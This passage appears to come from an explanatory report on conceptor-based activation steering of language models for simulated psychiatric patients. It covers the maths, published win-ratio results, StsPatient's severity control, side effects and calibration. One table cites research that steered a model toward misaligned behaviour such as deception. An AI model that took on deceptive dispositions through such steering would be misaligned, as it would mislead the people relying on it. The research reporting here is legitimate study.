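over the training activations x. The average is smallest when C reproduces every activation exactly, and the penalty is smallest when C is zero. This is a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts one set of numbers from another while penalising large coefficients. Here the model's activations predict themselves, α⁻² is the penalty, and the gate is ridge regression's usual shrinkage factor. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, which introduced the method, calls C a "regularized identity map".

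### Aperture and quota

A gate equals one half when σ = α⁻², so the aperture α sets how strong a direction must be to get through. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the halfway point from 1 to 0.25, and the gates in the example rise to 0.94 and 0.50. A very small aperture blocks nearly everything, while a very large one lets through every direction that appears in the training activations, however weakly.

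The right aperture depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the training activations would quadruple R and change the gates exactly as doubling α would. An aperture that suits one model or layer can therefore be far too wide for another.

The quota is the average of all d gates. In the example it is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.72 at α = 2. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes using the quota to choose which layer to steer. Researchers usually choose by training a classifier at every layer to tell the two sets of sentences apart, which takes labelled data and time. The quota comes directly from the conceptor, and it tends to be higher at layers where such classifiers do well. But the group's later paper cautions that this correlation is not a reliable rule for picking layers. The quota also rises whenever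 a layer's activations are larger, whether or not they carry more information about depression.

The group's conceptors are much less gradual than the one in the two-number example. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, has activations of 2,304 numbers, and the group fitted each conceptor to 200 sentences. Two hundred sentences can span at most 200 directions, so at least 2,104 of the gates must be zero. At an aperture of α = 10, the gates of the depression conceptor added up to 197.8 on average across layers, out of a possible 200, so nearly every gate was close to 0 or 1. The conceptor therefore keeps nearly all of the part of an activation that lies in the directions the training sentences span, and removes the rest.

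### Two ways to apply the filter

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* tests two ways of using C. Replacement substitutes the filtered activation for the original:

z' = βCz

Interpolation mixes the two:

z' = (1 − β)z + βCz

Suppose z = (1, 1), with equal amounts of low mood and worry, and α = 1. Replacement gives (0.8, 0.2) when β = 1 and (4, 1) when β = 5. Low mood is four times as large as worry in both cases, because β changes only the overall size. Interpolation with β = 0.6 gives (0.88, 0.52), because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Low mood is now 1.7 times as large as worry, although both have fallen. When β is between 0 and 1, interpolation can make a symptom stronger only relative to everything else.

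Replacement deletes everything outside the directions of the training sentences, at any strength. With only 200 short sentences, the deleted part may include much of what the model needs to write a coherent reply. Interpolation keeps a fraction 1 − β of that part, which is probably why it breaks the model's output less often.

A trainer could adjust β or α smoothly, which is presumably what NYU means by continuous control of intensity. But smooth changes in activations need not produce smooth changes in symptoms. The model still selects one token at a time, and *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) points out that a small change to the activations can alter one word and, through it, the rest of the reply. The formulas don't make β = 0.3 mild depression and β = 0.6 moderate, so the team would have to establish such a scale by having people rate the results.

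### NOT, AND and OR

Jaeger also defined operations that combine conceptors:

NOT C = I − C

C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C OR B = NOT (NOT C AND NOT B)

OR is the easiest to interpret because it amounts to adding the two R matrices. The result is the conceptor that researchers would get by merging the two training sets, but with a slightly wider aperture.

Let C be the depression conceptor from the example, and let B be an anxiety conceptor with the opposite gates, 0.2 for low mood and 0.8 for worry. The table adds poor sleep, a direction that is strong in both conditions. Since C and B have the same directions here, the formulas apply to each gate separately. For example, AND gives low mood a gate of 1/(1/0.8 + 1/0.2 − 1) = 0.19.

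| Conceptor | Low mood | Worry | Poor sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Anxiety | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NOT anxiety | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Depression AND anxiety | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Depression OR anxiety | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Depression AND NOT anxiety | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The operations obey many, but not all, of the laws of ordinary logic. In logic, "A and A" is A, but Jaeger showed that C AND C is C with a smaller aperture, and C OR C is C with a larger one. This is why the gate for poor sleep, which is 0.80 in both conceptors, falls to 0.67 under AND and rises to 0.89 under OR.

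The formula for AND fails at realistic sizes. It requires the inverse of C, which exists only if no gate is zero, and most gates of a conceptor fitted to 200 sentences are zero. Jaeger's general definition handles this by keeping only the directions that both conceptors let through. However, two different sets of 200 sentences in a space of 2,304 dimensions will almost never have a direction exactly in common, and without one AND returns nothing. A program therefore has to count near matches, and the result depends on how near they must be. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also conclude that AND is useful only for related concepts whose main directions overlap.

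All three operations need only the matrices, not the original data, which fits the plan to share conceptors between institutions. A recipient would have to run the same model, because the directions have no meaning outside the layer they came from. Anyone who knows C and α can also recover R, which raises a privacy question when the data are clinical interviews.

### A patient with both anxiety and depression

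AND is the wrong operation for simulating a patient with both anxiety and depression, despite its name, because it keeps what the two conditions share and suppresses the rest. In the table's example, the simulated patient would sleep badly but have little low mood or worry.

OR comes closer to describing a patient with both conditions, since it keeps what either one contains. But Jaeger introduced it for a signal that alternates between two patterns when an observer doesn't know which is active. Here, it describes a mixed group of anxious people and depressed people. It allows low mood and worry in the same patient but doesn't require both. If people with both conditions also talk in ways that neither group does, OR will miss that too. The direct solution is to fit a conceptor to interviews with people who have both, if enough such interviews exist.

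The choice between AND and OR has caused confusion before. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (STELLAR's lead) used conceptors to remove stereotypes from language models, including stereotypes about people who belong to two groups at once. The operation that handles these combinations is AND in the abstract but OR in the description of the method.

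AND NOT has a similar problem. A trainer might use it to request depression without anxiety. Because anxious people also sleep badly, this cuts poor sleep from 0.80 to 0.19 in the table, even though someone with depression alone can still have insomnia.

Jaeger also describes a weighted average of conceptors, which he used to blend one pattern gradually into another. A mixture of 70% depression and 30% anxiety would have gates of 0.62 for low mood, 0.38 for worry and 0.80 for poor sleep. This seems a more natural choice than any of the logical operations for a trainer who wants a mostly depressed, slightly anxious patient.

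STELLAR may not need to combine anxiety and depression, because one of the four symptom constructs in Wellcome's grant summary, "anxious/misery", appears to cover both. The same question would still arise for a patient with depression and psychosis.

### The topic of depression without the depressed end

A steering vector points from healthy language towards depressed language. A conceptor has no such arrow. For any activation z,

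C(−z) = −Cz

so C shrinks z and its opposite by the same amount. The depression conceptor turns (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.2) and (−1, −1) into (−0.8, −0.2). If a negative number for low mood means cheerfulness, the conceptor preserves cheerfulness just as well as low mood. The reason is that R multiplies each training activation x by itself. Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, reversing the sign of any training activation leaves R, and therefore C, unchanged.

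This matters in practice because *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* fits each conceptor to both ends of a concept, pooled together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first measuring how much a text is about mood and the second measuring its tone, from healthy (negative) to depressed (positive). Depressed sentences sit at (2, 1) and healthy ones at (2, −1). Pooling equal numbers of each gives R = diag(4, 1) and, with α = 1, gates of 0.8 and 0.5. Replacement with β = 2 then moves the depressed sentences to (3.2, 1) and the healthy ones to (3.2, −1). Both are now more about mood but unchanged in tone, so the conceptor has selected the topic of depression rather than the depressed end of it.

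One of the paper's sample outputs, a reply to a prompt about what it is like to feel hopeful about tomorrow, fits this account. With the depression conceptor switched on, the model still wrote warmly about hope, only with less list-like formatting than in its ordinary reply.

The group deliberately pooled positive and negative sentiment because they wanted to steer towards sentiment in general, and a vector that strengthens positive sentiment suppresses negative sentiment. For a simulated patient, however, whether the sentiment is positive or negative matters more than whether the text expresses sentiment at all.

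A pooled conceptor contains the line between the healthy and depressed averages, but no information about which way to move along it. If researchers measure activations from the midpoint of two equally large sets, the difference δ between the depressed and healthy averages enters R only as ¼δδᵀ, which is the same for δ and −δ. The paper also argues that a pooled conceptor can achieve anything a steering vector can, because its main directions contain nearly all of this line, but that conclusion does not follow.

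### Supplying the missing direction

One option is to fit the conceptor to depressed language only. In the example, R then has a single strong direction, along (2, 1), with σ = 5 and a gate of 5/6. Replacement with β = 1 moves a healthy sentence from (2, −1) to (1, 0.5), so its tone changes from healthy to depressed. C still scales opposite vectors by the same factor, but the healthy sentence is not the opposite of the depressed one. Both are about mood, and C keeps this shared part and adds the depressed tone to it.

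That only works if researchers measure activations from a suitable origin. If they first subtract the midpoint, (2, 0), the depressed sentences sit at (0, 1) and the healthy ones at the opposite point, (0, −1). *The Geometry of Conceptors* proves that fitting the depressed average alone then gives the same conceptor as fitting both averages, so the conceptor again fails to distinguish depressed from healthy. If researchers instead measure from the depressed average and shrink each activation's distance from it, every activation moves towards depressed language. The direction then comes from the choice of origin, and the matrix determines only how far each activation moves along each axis.

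Razdan and Balamurugan examine this division of labour. They point out that a conceptor fitted to one class describes how members of that class vary among themselves, and that nothing in the fitting teaches it to separate the class from its opposite. The formula they study is meant to suppress a trait:

z' = m + β(I − C)(z − m)

where m is the average activation for the trait. It looks like a damping filter. But if a gate is 0.1, NOT leaves 0.9 of the distance from m, and β = 2 turns that into 1.8, so the activation moves further away. At their main setting this happened in every direction, and removing C while keeping m and β made no consistent difference to how strongly the replies showed the trait. Any test of STELLAR's conceptors needs the same control, because the origin or the multiplier may be doing the work.

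Researchers can also add a steering vector after the filter. With β = 1, the pooled conceptor moves the healthy sentence from (2, −1) to (1.6, −0.5). Adding the vector (0, 1), which is half the difference between the two averages, then moves it to (1.6, 0.5), on the depressed side. The vector sets the direction of the shift and the conceptor scales the coordinates, but researchers would need to show that the combination works better than the vector alone.

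The third option is to let the prompt choose the end. If a persona already describes a depressed person, the activations should start on the depressed side, and steering only has to strengthen what is there. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues test a suitable formula:

z' = z + tC(z − c)

where c is the midpoint and t the strength. In the example, with t = 1, a tone of 1 becomes 1.5 and a tone of −1 becomes −1.5. Conceptors fitted to both ends are well suited to this, and strengthened both more consistently in the group's tests than conceptors fitted to one end and neutral text.

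This is probably the most natural way to adjust intensity, and it would work with the detailed symptom profiles that make prompted patients more varied. But the formula would exaggerate any brief moment of cheer, such as when a depressed patient talks about a grandchild, along with the low mood.

Neither Wellcome's summary nor NYU's website specifies which of these methods STELLAR will use. Wellcome's summary calls conceptors "advanced steering vectors", which hides the problem that a conceptor, unlike a vector, has no direction.

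### From recurrent networks to language models

The missing direction did not matter in the work for which Jaeger invented conceptors. He studied recurrent networks, in which the activity of the neurons at one moment feeds into the next. He drove a network of 100 randomly connected neurons with several signals in turn, such as sine waves of slightly different frequencies, and fitted a conceptor to the activity that each signal produced. He then retrained the connections so that the network could produce the signals without any input. With several signals stored, its behaviour was unpredictable until he inserted a conceptor into the loop:

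x(n+1) = C tanh(Wx(n))

Here x(n) is the activity at step n, W contains the connections, and tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1. Inserting the conceptor for one sine wave made the network reproduce that wave. A sine wave is below zero as often as above it, so a filter that treats a value and its negative alike loses nothing.

The same property was an advantage in debiasing, where pooling the male and female ends is the right choice because removing gender from a representation means removing both. In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They fitted a conceptor to gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and used NOT to shrink the directions it had found. On one widely used set of embeddings, a score for how strongly men were associated with careers and women with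 family fell from 1.78 to 0.13, where 0 means no association.

Results for BERT, an early language model, were much less consistent. With the list of pronouns, its score rose slightly, from 1.21 to 1.31. Yifei and colleagues later blamed the choice of words and got better results after removing outliers from the lists. A conceptor captures whatever its training examples have in common, intended or not, and the same will be true when those examples are recordings of psychiatric interviews.

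In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) used conceptors to produce concepts, whereas earlier work had removed them. The paper grew out of Postmus's bachelor's thesis of the same title, which Jaeger co-supervised. They steered the language models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX with a separate conceptor for each task, such as translating a word or giving its antonym, and fitted each conceptor only to examples of its task. The sign problem became serious when the NYU and Penn group returned to pooling opposite ends, as in debiasing, but used the conceptor to strengthen a concept instead of removing it.

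## What steering experiments have shown so far

In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues published the STELLAR team's main tests of conceptor steering in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. They steered two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT, on sentiment, political leaning and depression. They fitted each conceptor to 100 pairs of contrasting sentences. The depression pairs covered every symptom on the PHQ-9 except suicidal thoughts, so the tests do not show whether steering can make a model portray a suicidal patient.

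Each model answered single prompts, once with steering and once without, and an automatic classifier scored both replies. The win ratio is the share of prompts on which the steered reply scored higher, so steering that does nothing should give a ratio of about 0.50. For depression, the classifier estimated a PHQ-9 score from the text. The tests included no interviews or clinician ratings. They also didn't compare steering with prompted patients, so they can't support NYU's claim that conceptors, unlike prompts, allow continuous control of intensity.

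### A small effect on depression

The group first tried many settings on 50 prompts per concept and kept the best setting for each layer. On the smaller model, conceptors reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers, while two methods of adding a vector stayed between 0.50 and 0.62. Luck could explain part of this gap, because the group picked from 63 combinations of aperture and strength for the conceptors at each layer, but from only four strengths for the vectors. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win ratio is 0.07. If no setting had any effect and all the results were independent, the best of 63 would score about 0.67 on average, and the best of four about 0.57. Similar settings give similar results, so luck adds less than this, but it still favours the conceptors.

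The group then used 500 new prompts per concept, which is a much fairer test.

| Concept | Model | Conceptor | Mean-difference vector | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 billion | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 9 billion | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Political leaning | 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Political leaning | 9 billion | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Depression | 2 billion | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
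| Depression | 9 billion | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The standard error is now √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.02. For depression on the larger model, 0.57 is about three standard errors above 0.50, so the conceptor almost certainly had some effect. On the smaller model, 0.54 is less than two standard errors above 0.50, and chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 0.50 about 7% of the time. Neither result shows that conceptors steer depression better than vectors do. On the larger model, the conceptor beat the best vector by 0.02, or ten prompts out of 500. The conceptors' advantage on sentiment is much clearer.

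Postmus and Abreu had found larger gains in 2024, on tasks with one right answer. When steered with conceptors, GPT-J gave the correct antonym 52% of the time and the correct capital city 82% of the time, compared with 31% and 64% for the better of two kinds of steering vector. Depression is a much vaguer target, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that steering several layers at once may help.

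One of the two conceptor methods also produced less broken text than either vector method. The group counted a setting as degenerate if its replies averaged more than twice the length of unsteered ones, which usually meant the model was repeating itself. By this measure, 13% of settings were degenerate for conceptor interpolation, which mixes the filtered activation with the original, compared with 30% for mean-difference vectors, 38% for conceptor replacement and 58% for simple addition. The paper's headline comparison, 13% against 58%, is between the better conceptor method and the worse vector method.

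These rates depend on which steering strengths the group tried, and interpolation may be safer partly because its effect is weaker. For sentiment on the smaller model, the median interpolation setting had a win ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.52 for replacement. A trainer needs a setting that changes the patient and keeps the text readable, but the paper gives no degeneration rate for the settings that worked.

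### What counts as a win

Half of the test prompts for depression came from the healthy end of the concept, and the group designed its conceptors to strengthen whichever end a prompt already suggested. A win on the healthy prompts therefore appears to mean a healthier reply rather than a more depressed one.

The paper reports separate results for each end of the scale only for sentiment. The conceptor scored 0.76 on positive prompts and 0.48 on negative ones, so it made cheerful replies more cheerful but left gloomy ones about the same. An ordinary steering vector pointing from positive to negative scored 0.72 on the negative prompts. It scored only 0.21 on the positive prompts, but that matters little for simulating low mood.

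The group did not test a one-way vector from healthy to depressed language, which is the most obvious alternative to STELLAR's method. Its mean-difference vector ran from neutral sentences to the average of both ends, because the group wanted to treat the two ends equally.

One multiple-choice test on politics gives weak evidence against the idea that a persona in the prompt might supply the direction a conceptor lacks. Telling the smaller model that it was a Republican cut its left-leaning answers from 70% to 50% and raised its right-leaning ones from 22% to 44%. Adding the conceptor then raised left-leaning answers to 54% and right-leaning ones to 46%, which eliminated neutral answers but did not move the model further right overall. The evidence is weak because the prompt had left the model almost evenly split, with no clear side for the conceptor to strengthen.

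The paper prints three replies written with the depression conceptor switched on, all warm and hopeful. Given a prompt about the comfort of being among people who care, the steered model described a familiar embrace and a wave of peace. Given another about a friendship that makes the writer feel valued, it described laughter and comfortable silences with a best friend called Sarah. The unsteered replies had the same tone. All three prompts called for something pleasant, so a conceptor that strengthens the existing tone would keep the replies pleasant. The paper includes no reply to a bleak prompt, which would have been more informative.

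The examples for sentiment are closer to what simulating a patient requires. When asked what it loved most about its family, the unsteered model replied that it was a language model and had none, while the steered model talked about annual camping trips. Steering can evidently make a model speak as a person, though a persona in a prompt does this too. When writing about betrayal, the steered model described feeling alone and unable to speak of it, but a few sentences later it described having healed and learned to forgive. Someone in a depressive episode would rarely reach that point without help, and a simulated patient who had already reached it would leave a trainee little to ask about.

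### Combining concepts

NYU also cites the logical operations AND, OR and NOT as an advantage of conceptors over prompts. To test them, the group wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one answer that fitted both concepts, two that each fitted only one, and one that was neutral. The table gives the average probability that the smaller model assigned to the answer each operation should favour.

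| Operation | Answer it should favour | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Because AND needs related concepts, the group chose one pair with little overlap and one with more. On a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (all shared), politics and sentiment overlapped by about 0.19, and abortion and LGBTQ rights by about 0.50. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the probability of the combined answer without making the model choose it more often.

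AND NOT did better, raising the share of questions on which the model chose the intended answer from 27% to 36% for sentiment without politics, and from 19% to 30% for abortion without LGBTQ rights. These gains are still modest, and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than sustaining a combination of symptoms through an interview.

The group did not test OR, reasoning that its behaviour follows from the same geometry. This leaves a gap for STELLAR, because OR comes closer than AND to describing a patient with two conditions. No test combined psychiatric symptoms either. The paper reports depression's overlap only with sentiment (0.34) and politics (0.20), so readers could not use it to predict how depression would combine with anxiety or psychosis.

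Postmus and Abreu's experiments suggest that fitting one conceptor directly to a combined task usually works better than joining two conceptors with AND. They tested three combinations of word tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word in French. Joining two conceptors with AND beat averaging two steering vectors on all three. But on two of them, it did worse than a plain steering vector made from examples of the combined task, and a conceptor made from those examples did better still.

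### A simulated patient with adjustable impairment

The closest published test of what STELLAR aims to build is *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026), which comes from another group and does not use conceptors. It presents StsPatient, a simulated patient with an adjustable problem in one of five areas: memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding.

For each area, GPT-5 wrote about 1,000 pairs of replies to the same clinician's question, one from an impaired patient and one from a healthy person. The researchers added pairs of instructions that told a model to act as one or the other. They ran both sets through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and averaged the differences in its activations within each pair to make a steering vector for each area. They then searched for the lowest steering strength at which a language model judge could detect the impairment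 and the text still made sense.

StsPatient makes a simulated patient's condition more severe by applying the steering vector more often, while keeping its strength fixed. Most steering methods would increase the strength instead. At a severity of 0.3, each new token has a 30% chance of getting the vector, and at 0.9 nearly all tokens get it. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because changing a vector's strength tends to have unpredictable effects.

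Five graduate students interviewed patients simulated with StsPatient and with the comparison methods: a plain instruction, versions of Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh adapted to cognitive impairment, and Role Vectors, an earlier method that scales the strength of steering. The students then rated interviews that others had conducted. The table shows their ratings of 50 interviews per method and the result of a separate test in which they ranked three interviews by severity.

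| Students' ratings | StsPatient | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the intended impairment | 82% | 70% (Roleplay-doh with GPT-5) |
| Saw something else instead or as well | 28% | 34% (Role Vectors) |
| Authenticity, out of 5 | 3.94 | 3.91 (Patient-Ψ with GPT-5) |
| Value for training, out of 5 | 4.23 | 3.88 (Roleplay-doh with GPT-5) |
| Ranked three severities correctly | 92% | 80% (Role Vectors) |

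The severity result is the most relevant to STELLAR, and it is good evidence that steering can give a small model a usable severity control. When Qwen3-8B was told the severity in words, a language model judged three interviews to be in the right order only 41% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. It is less clear that steering beats prompting in general, because the severity test did not include prompts with detailed descriptions of each level.

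The test was also fairly easy because there were gaps between the settings for mild (0.1 to 0.3), moderate (0.4 to 0.6) and severe (0.7 to 0.9). In a separate comparison in the same paper, the figure was 77% instead of 92%, perhaps because the settings had no such gaps.

StsPatient scored about the same as a prompted patient on authenticity, though it ran on a much smaller model. Raters recognised its impairments in six more interviews out of 50. The raters were graduate students who had studied the subject for the experiment, not experienced clinicians. The vectors also came from GPT-5's portrayal of an impaired patient, so an impairment could be easy to recognise because it was stereotyped.

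Zhang and colleagues used invented replies because they needed an impaired and a healthy answer to the same question from otherwise identical people to isolate an impairment, and real recordings contain no such pairs. Comparing two different people would mix the effects of the impairment with differences in their vocabulary and choice of topic. STELLAR will face this problem when it fits conceptors to real interviews.

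The printed examples show mixed results. In one, a clinician asks whether the patient has been using a pill organiser. At a severity of zero, the patient says they have. At 0.5, they think they may have missed a few days, and at 1.0 they can barely say what the organiser is. In the attention example, the setting was supposed to change only how well the patient concentrates, but the patient's rating of the same back pain also changes. It is six or seven when the patient is unimpaired, eight at a severity of 0.2, three or four at 0.4, and eight or nine at 0.5.

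At a severity of 0.6, the simulated patient with poor social understanding says that everyone would be better off without them. A trainee should recognize this as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had asked the program to simulate. Higher settings produced profanity and insults, but settings below 0.8 avoided flagged language in the researchers' tests.

They also added the memory and processing-speed vectors together and got a plausible reply that was both hesitant and forgetful. This was a single example without ratings, and Zhang and colleagues conclude only that such combinations work to a certain extent.

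### How reliable steering is in general

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that early steering results encouraged much optimism, which later work has dampened. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that steering vectors are brittle when prompts change and that their effects vary between models. This brittleness matters for simulated patients because the prompts change throughout an interview.

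How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, on Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each behaviour came through, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
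| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognisable types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply facts about a person. This is fairly encouraging for STELLAR, because the personality traits they studied included neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood that is close to what the team wants to adjust. Their conclusion also suggests using the prompt for the patient's biography and steering for the symptoms.

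However, steered replies scored only 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. These averages appear to include very strong settings that no developer would use, so they exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. But relevance and coherence fell steadily as the strength rose, and a simulated patient who ignores the question could seem to have disordered thinking when the program is simply failing.

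*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces unreliability mainly to training pairs that point in inconsistent directions. Pairs for depression are probably inconsistent in this way, since they cover symptoms as different as poor sleep and guilt. Conceptors should work better than single vectors here, but results on 500 prompts show little sign of an improvement so far.

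Steering one behaviour usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They could reliably steer only 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. Each successful steering vector also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these side effects are not just noise from disturbing the model.

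A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering's side effects. The length of an answer is a clue in a psychiatric interview, so if a conceptor for anxiety also made the simulated patient more talkative, a trainee might suspect something other than anxiety.

The effects were often asymmetric too. Steering one of the models towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So even if raising depression also raises anxiety, a STELLAR developer can't assume that raising anxiety will raise depression.

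Using unsteered text alone, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct in 50 to 58%. The STELLAR team could use a similar method to decide which symptoms to check first, but it would still have to check them.

These were behaviours of an AI assistant, not psychiatric symptoms, and language models scored them. Two model judges agreed closely, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 selected behaviours, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not report comparable side effects for conceptors. If the team steers depression, it will need to measure anxiety, psychosis and talkativeness at the same time.

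### From steering strength to a severity scale

NYU promises "precisely calibrated" symptoms, so if a trainer asks for moderate depression, experienced clinicians who interview the simulated patient should rate the depression as moderate. The team's May paper does not attempt this calibration. It reports a win ratio, which measures how often steering raised a score but not by how much, and it does not plot depression scores against steering strength.

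Zhang and colleagues state that StsPatient also lacks such a scale. A severity of 0.5 means the program applies the vector to about half of the tokens, and they warn against reading it as "moderate impairment". They propose that clinicians set the ranges once for each area. In their example, mild memory problems might run from 0.1 to 0.3 and mild reasoning problems from 0.3 to 0.5.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) describes a more exact procedure for personality traits. Researchers generate replies at several steering strengths, measure the trait at each one, and fit a curve that never falls. They then use the curve to find the smallest strength that gives the score they want.

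Suppose clinicians rated simulated patients at steering strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average PHQ-9 scores were 6, 5, 12 and 17. The dip from 6 to 5 is probably noise, so the method replaces both scores with 5.5. If a trainer wants a score of 10, the method interpolates between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives a strength of about 0.54. If a trainer wants a score of 22, which is outside the measured range, the program should report that it can't produce such a patient. The researchers then test the curve relating strength to score on new questions, and measure it again whenever the steering component changes.

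Steering may not be able to simulate some patients. Bas and Novak found that most traits grew stronger as steering increased to a moderate strength, then weakened as the text became incoherent. Severe depression could require a stronger trait than steering can produce at its peak, and calibration would not fix that. StsPatient keeps the steering strength fixed and varies how often it is applied. This might extend the usable range, and the team could try it with conceptors.

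Stronger steering can also change the kind of distress as well as its amount. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports steering 25 models along a direction associated with pain and asking them to complete a sentence about how they felt. As the strength rose, the answers went from calm to lost and lonely, then to desperate and ashamed, and finally to repetition or nonsense. Some models reached that last stage at a strength of 1 and others only at 2 or 3, so a scale made for one model would fail on another.

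Adding a fixed amount to the model's activations also has a different effect when the simulated patient already sounds depressed. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proposes setting the activation to a chosen level instead. If the target is 5 along some direction, the program adds 3 to an activation at 2 and nothing to one already at 5. This should make personas more comparable, but the level describes the model's activations and is not a clinical score.

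Some evidence suggests that steering can follow a numerical scale better than prompting does. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared steering with writing a number into the prompt as ways to vary qualities such as formality over seven levels. A language model judged the results, and steering produced the steeper change in 29 of 35 comparisons. A steeper change is not necessarily more accurate, since a method can overshoot, and formality is much simpler than depression.

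The team could take its scores from an established clinical scale. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, to test models retrained on unhealthy choices. The retrained models were more likely to select the depressed answers, even though the questionnaire had not been part of their training. But the PHQ-9 results for prompted patients show that a model can give the right answers and still resemble no real patient. Since trainees will interview STELLAR's patients, the scores should instead come from clinicians who have interviewed them without knowing the setting.

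### Sharing conceptors between institutions

NYU plans to distribute its conceptors to other institutions "without retraining". This is possible only if the recipient runs the same model and can change its activations, because each conceptor works at only one layer of one model.

Within those limits, conceptors are easy to share. Postmus and Abreu calculate that a conceptor takes up 67 megabytes for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and 268 megabytes for a model with 8,192. A developer can also merge the conceptor into the model's existing weights, so that steering adds almost no computation when the model runs.

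Making a new conceptor for another model is also quick. On the larger Gemma model, the calculation took about 30 seconds per concept. But it requires the original sentences. If these come from confidential psychiatric interviews, a hospital in another country could not simply repeat the calculation on a model of its choice. The STELLAR team could do it for several popular open models and publish the results, but it would also have to repeat the much slower clinical calibration for each one.

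StsPatient offers some evidence that a steering method can work on more than one model. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their vectors for Llama-3-8B and got the right order of severity in 89% of cases, compared with 94% for Qwen3-8B, this time with a language model as the judge. Because they rebuilt the vectors, the result doesn't show that vectors made for one model work on another.

Researchers have also transferred steering vectors between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with vectors from its 1- and 3-billion-weight versions. This required fitting a matrix to translate between the models' activations, and depended on the models having a similar geometry. *PRISM* (2026) describes another way to fit such a matrix between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Researchers give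 both models the same harmless text, record their activations and fit the matrix to predict one set from the other.

Both papers transferred single directions between models, but the same method could extend to conceptors. If a matrix W converts the first model's activations into the second's, then R, the table of activation strengths behind a conceptor, becomes WRWᵀ (ignoring any constant offset). The recipient could calculate a new conceptor from that without seeing any interviews. Errors in W would carry over into the new conceptor. The evidence so far comes from models in the same family, so a hospital that switched from Gemma to Llama would be relying on a kind of transfer that neither paper has tested.

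## The interviews that supply the symptoms

So far the STELLAR team has fitted its conceptors to short sentences written for the purpose. It plans to fit them to real speech from psychiatric interviews with thousands of young people in the Philadelphia area, conducted around 2010. The interviewers' questions and the participants' answers will limit the symptoms a simulated patient can show. Many of the participants were children, talking about private matters to researchers studying genes and brain development.

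### Who took part

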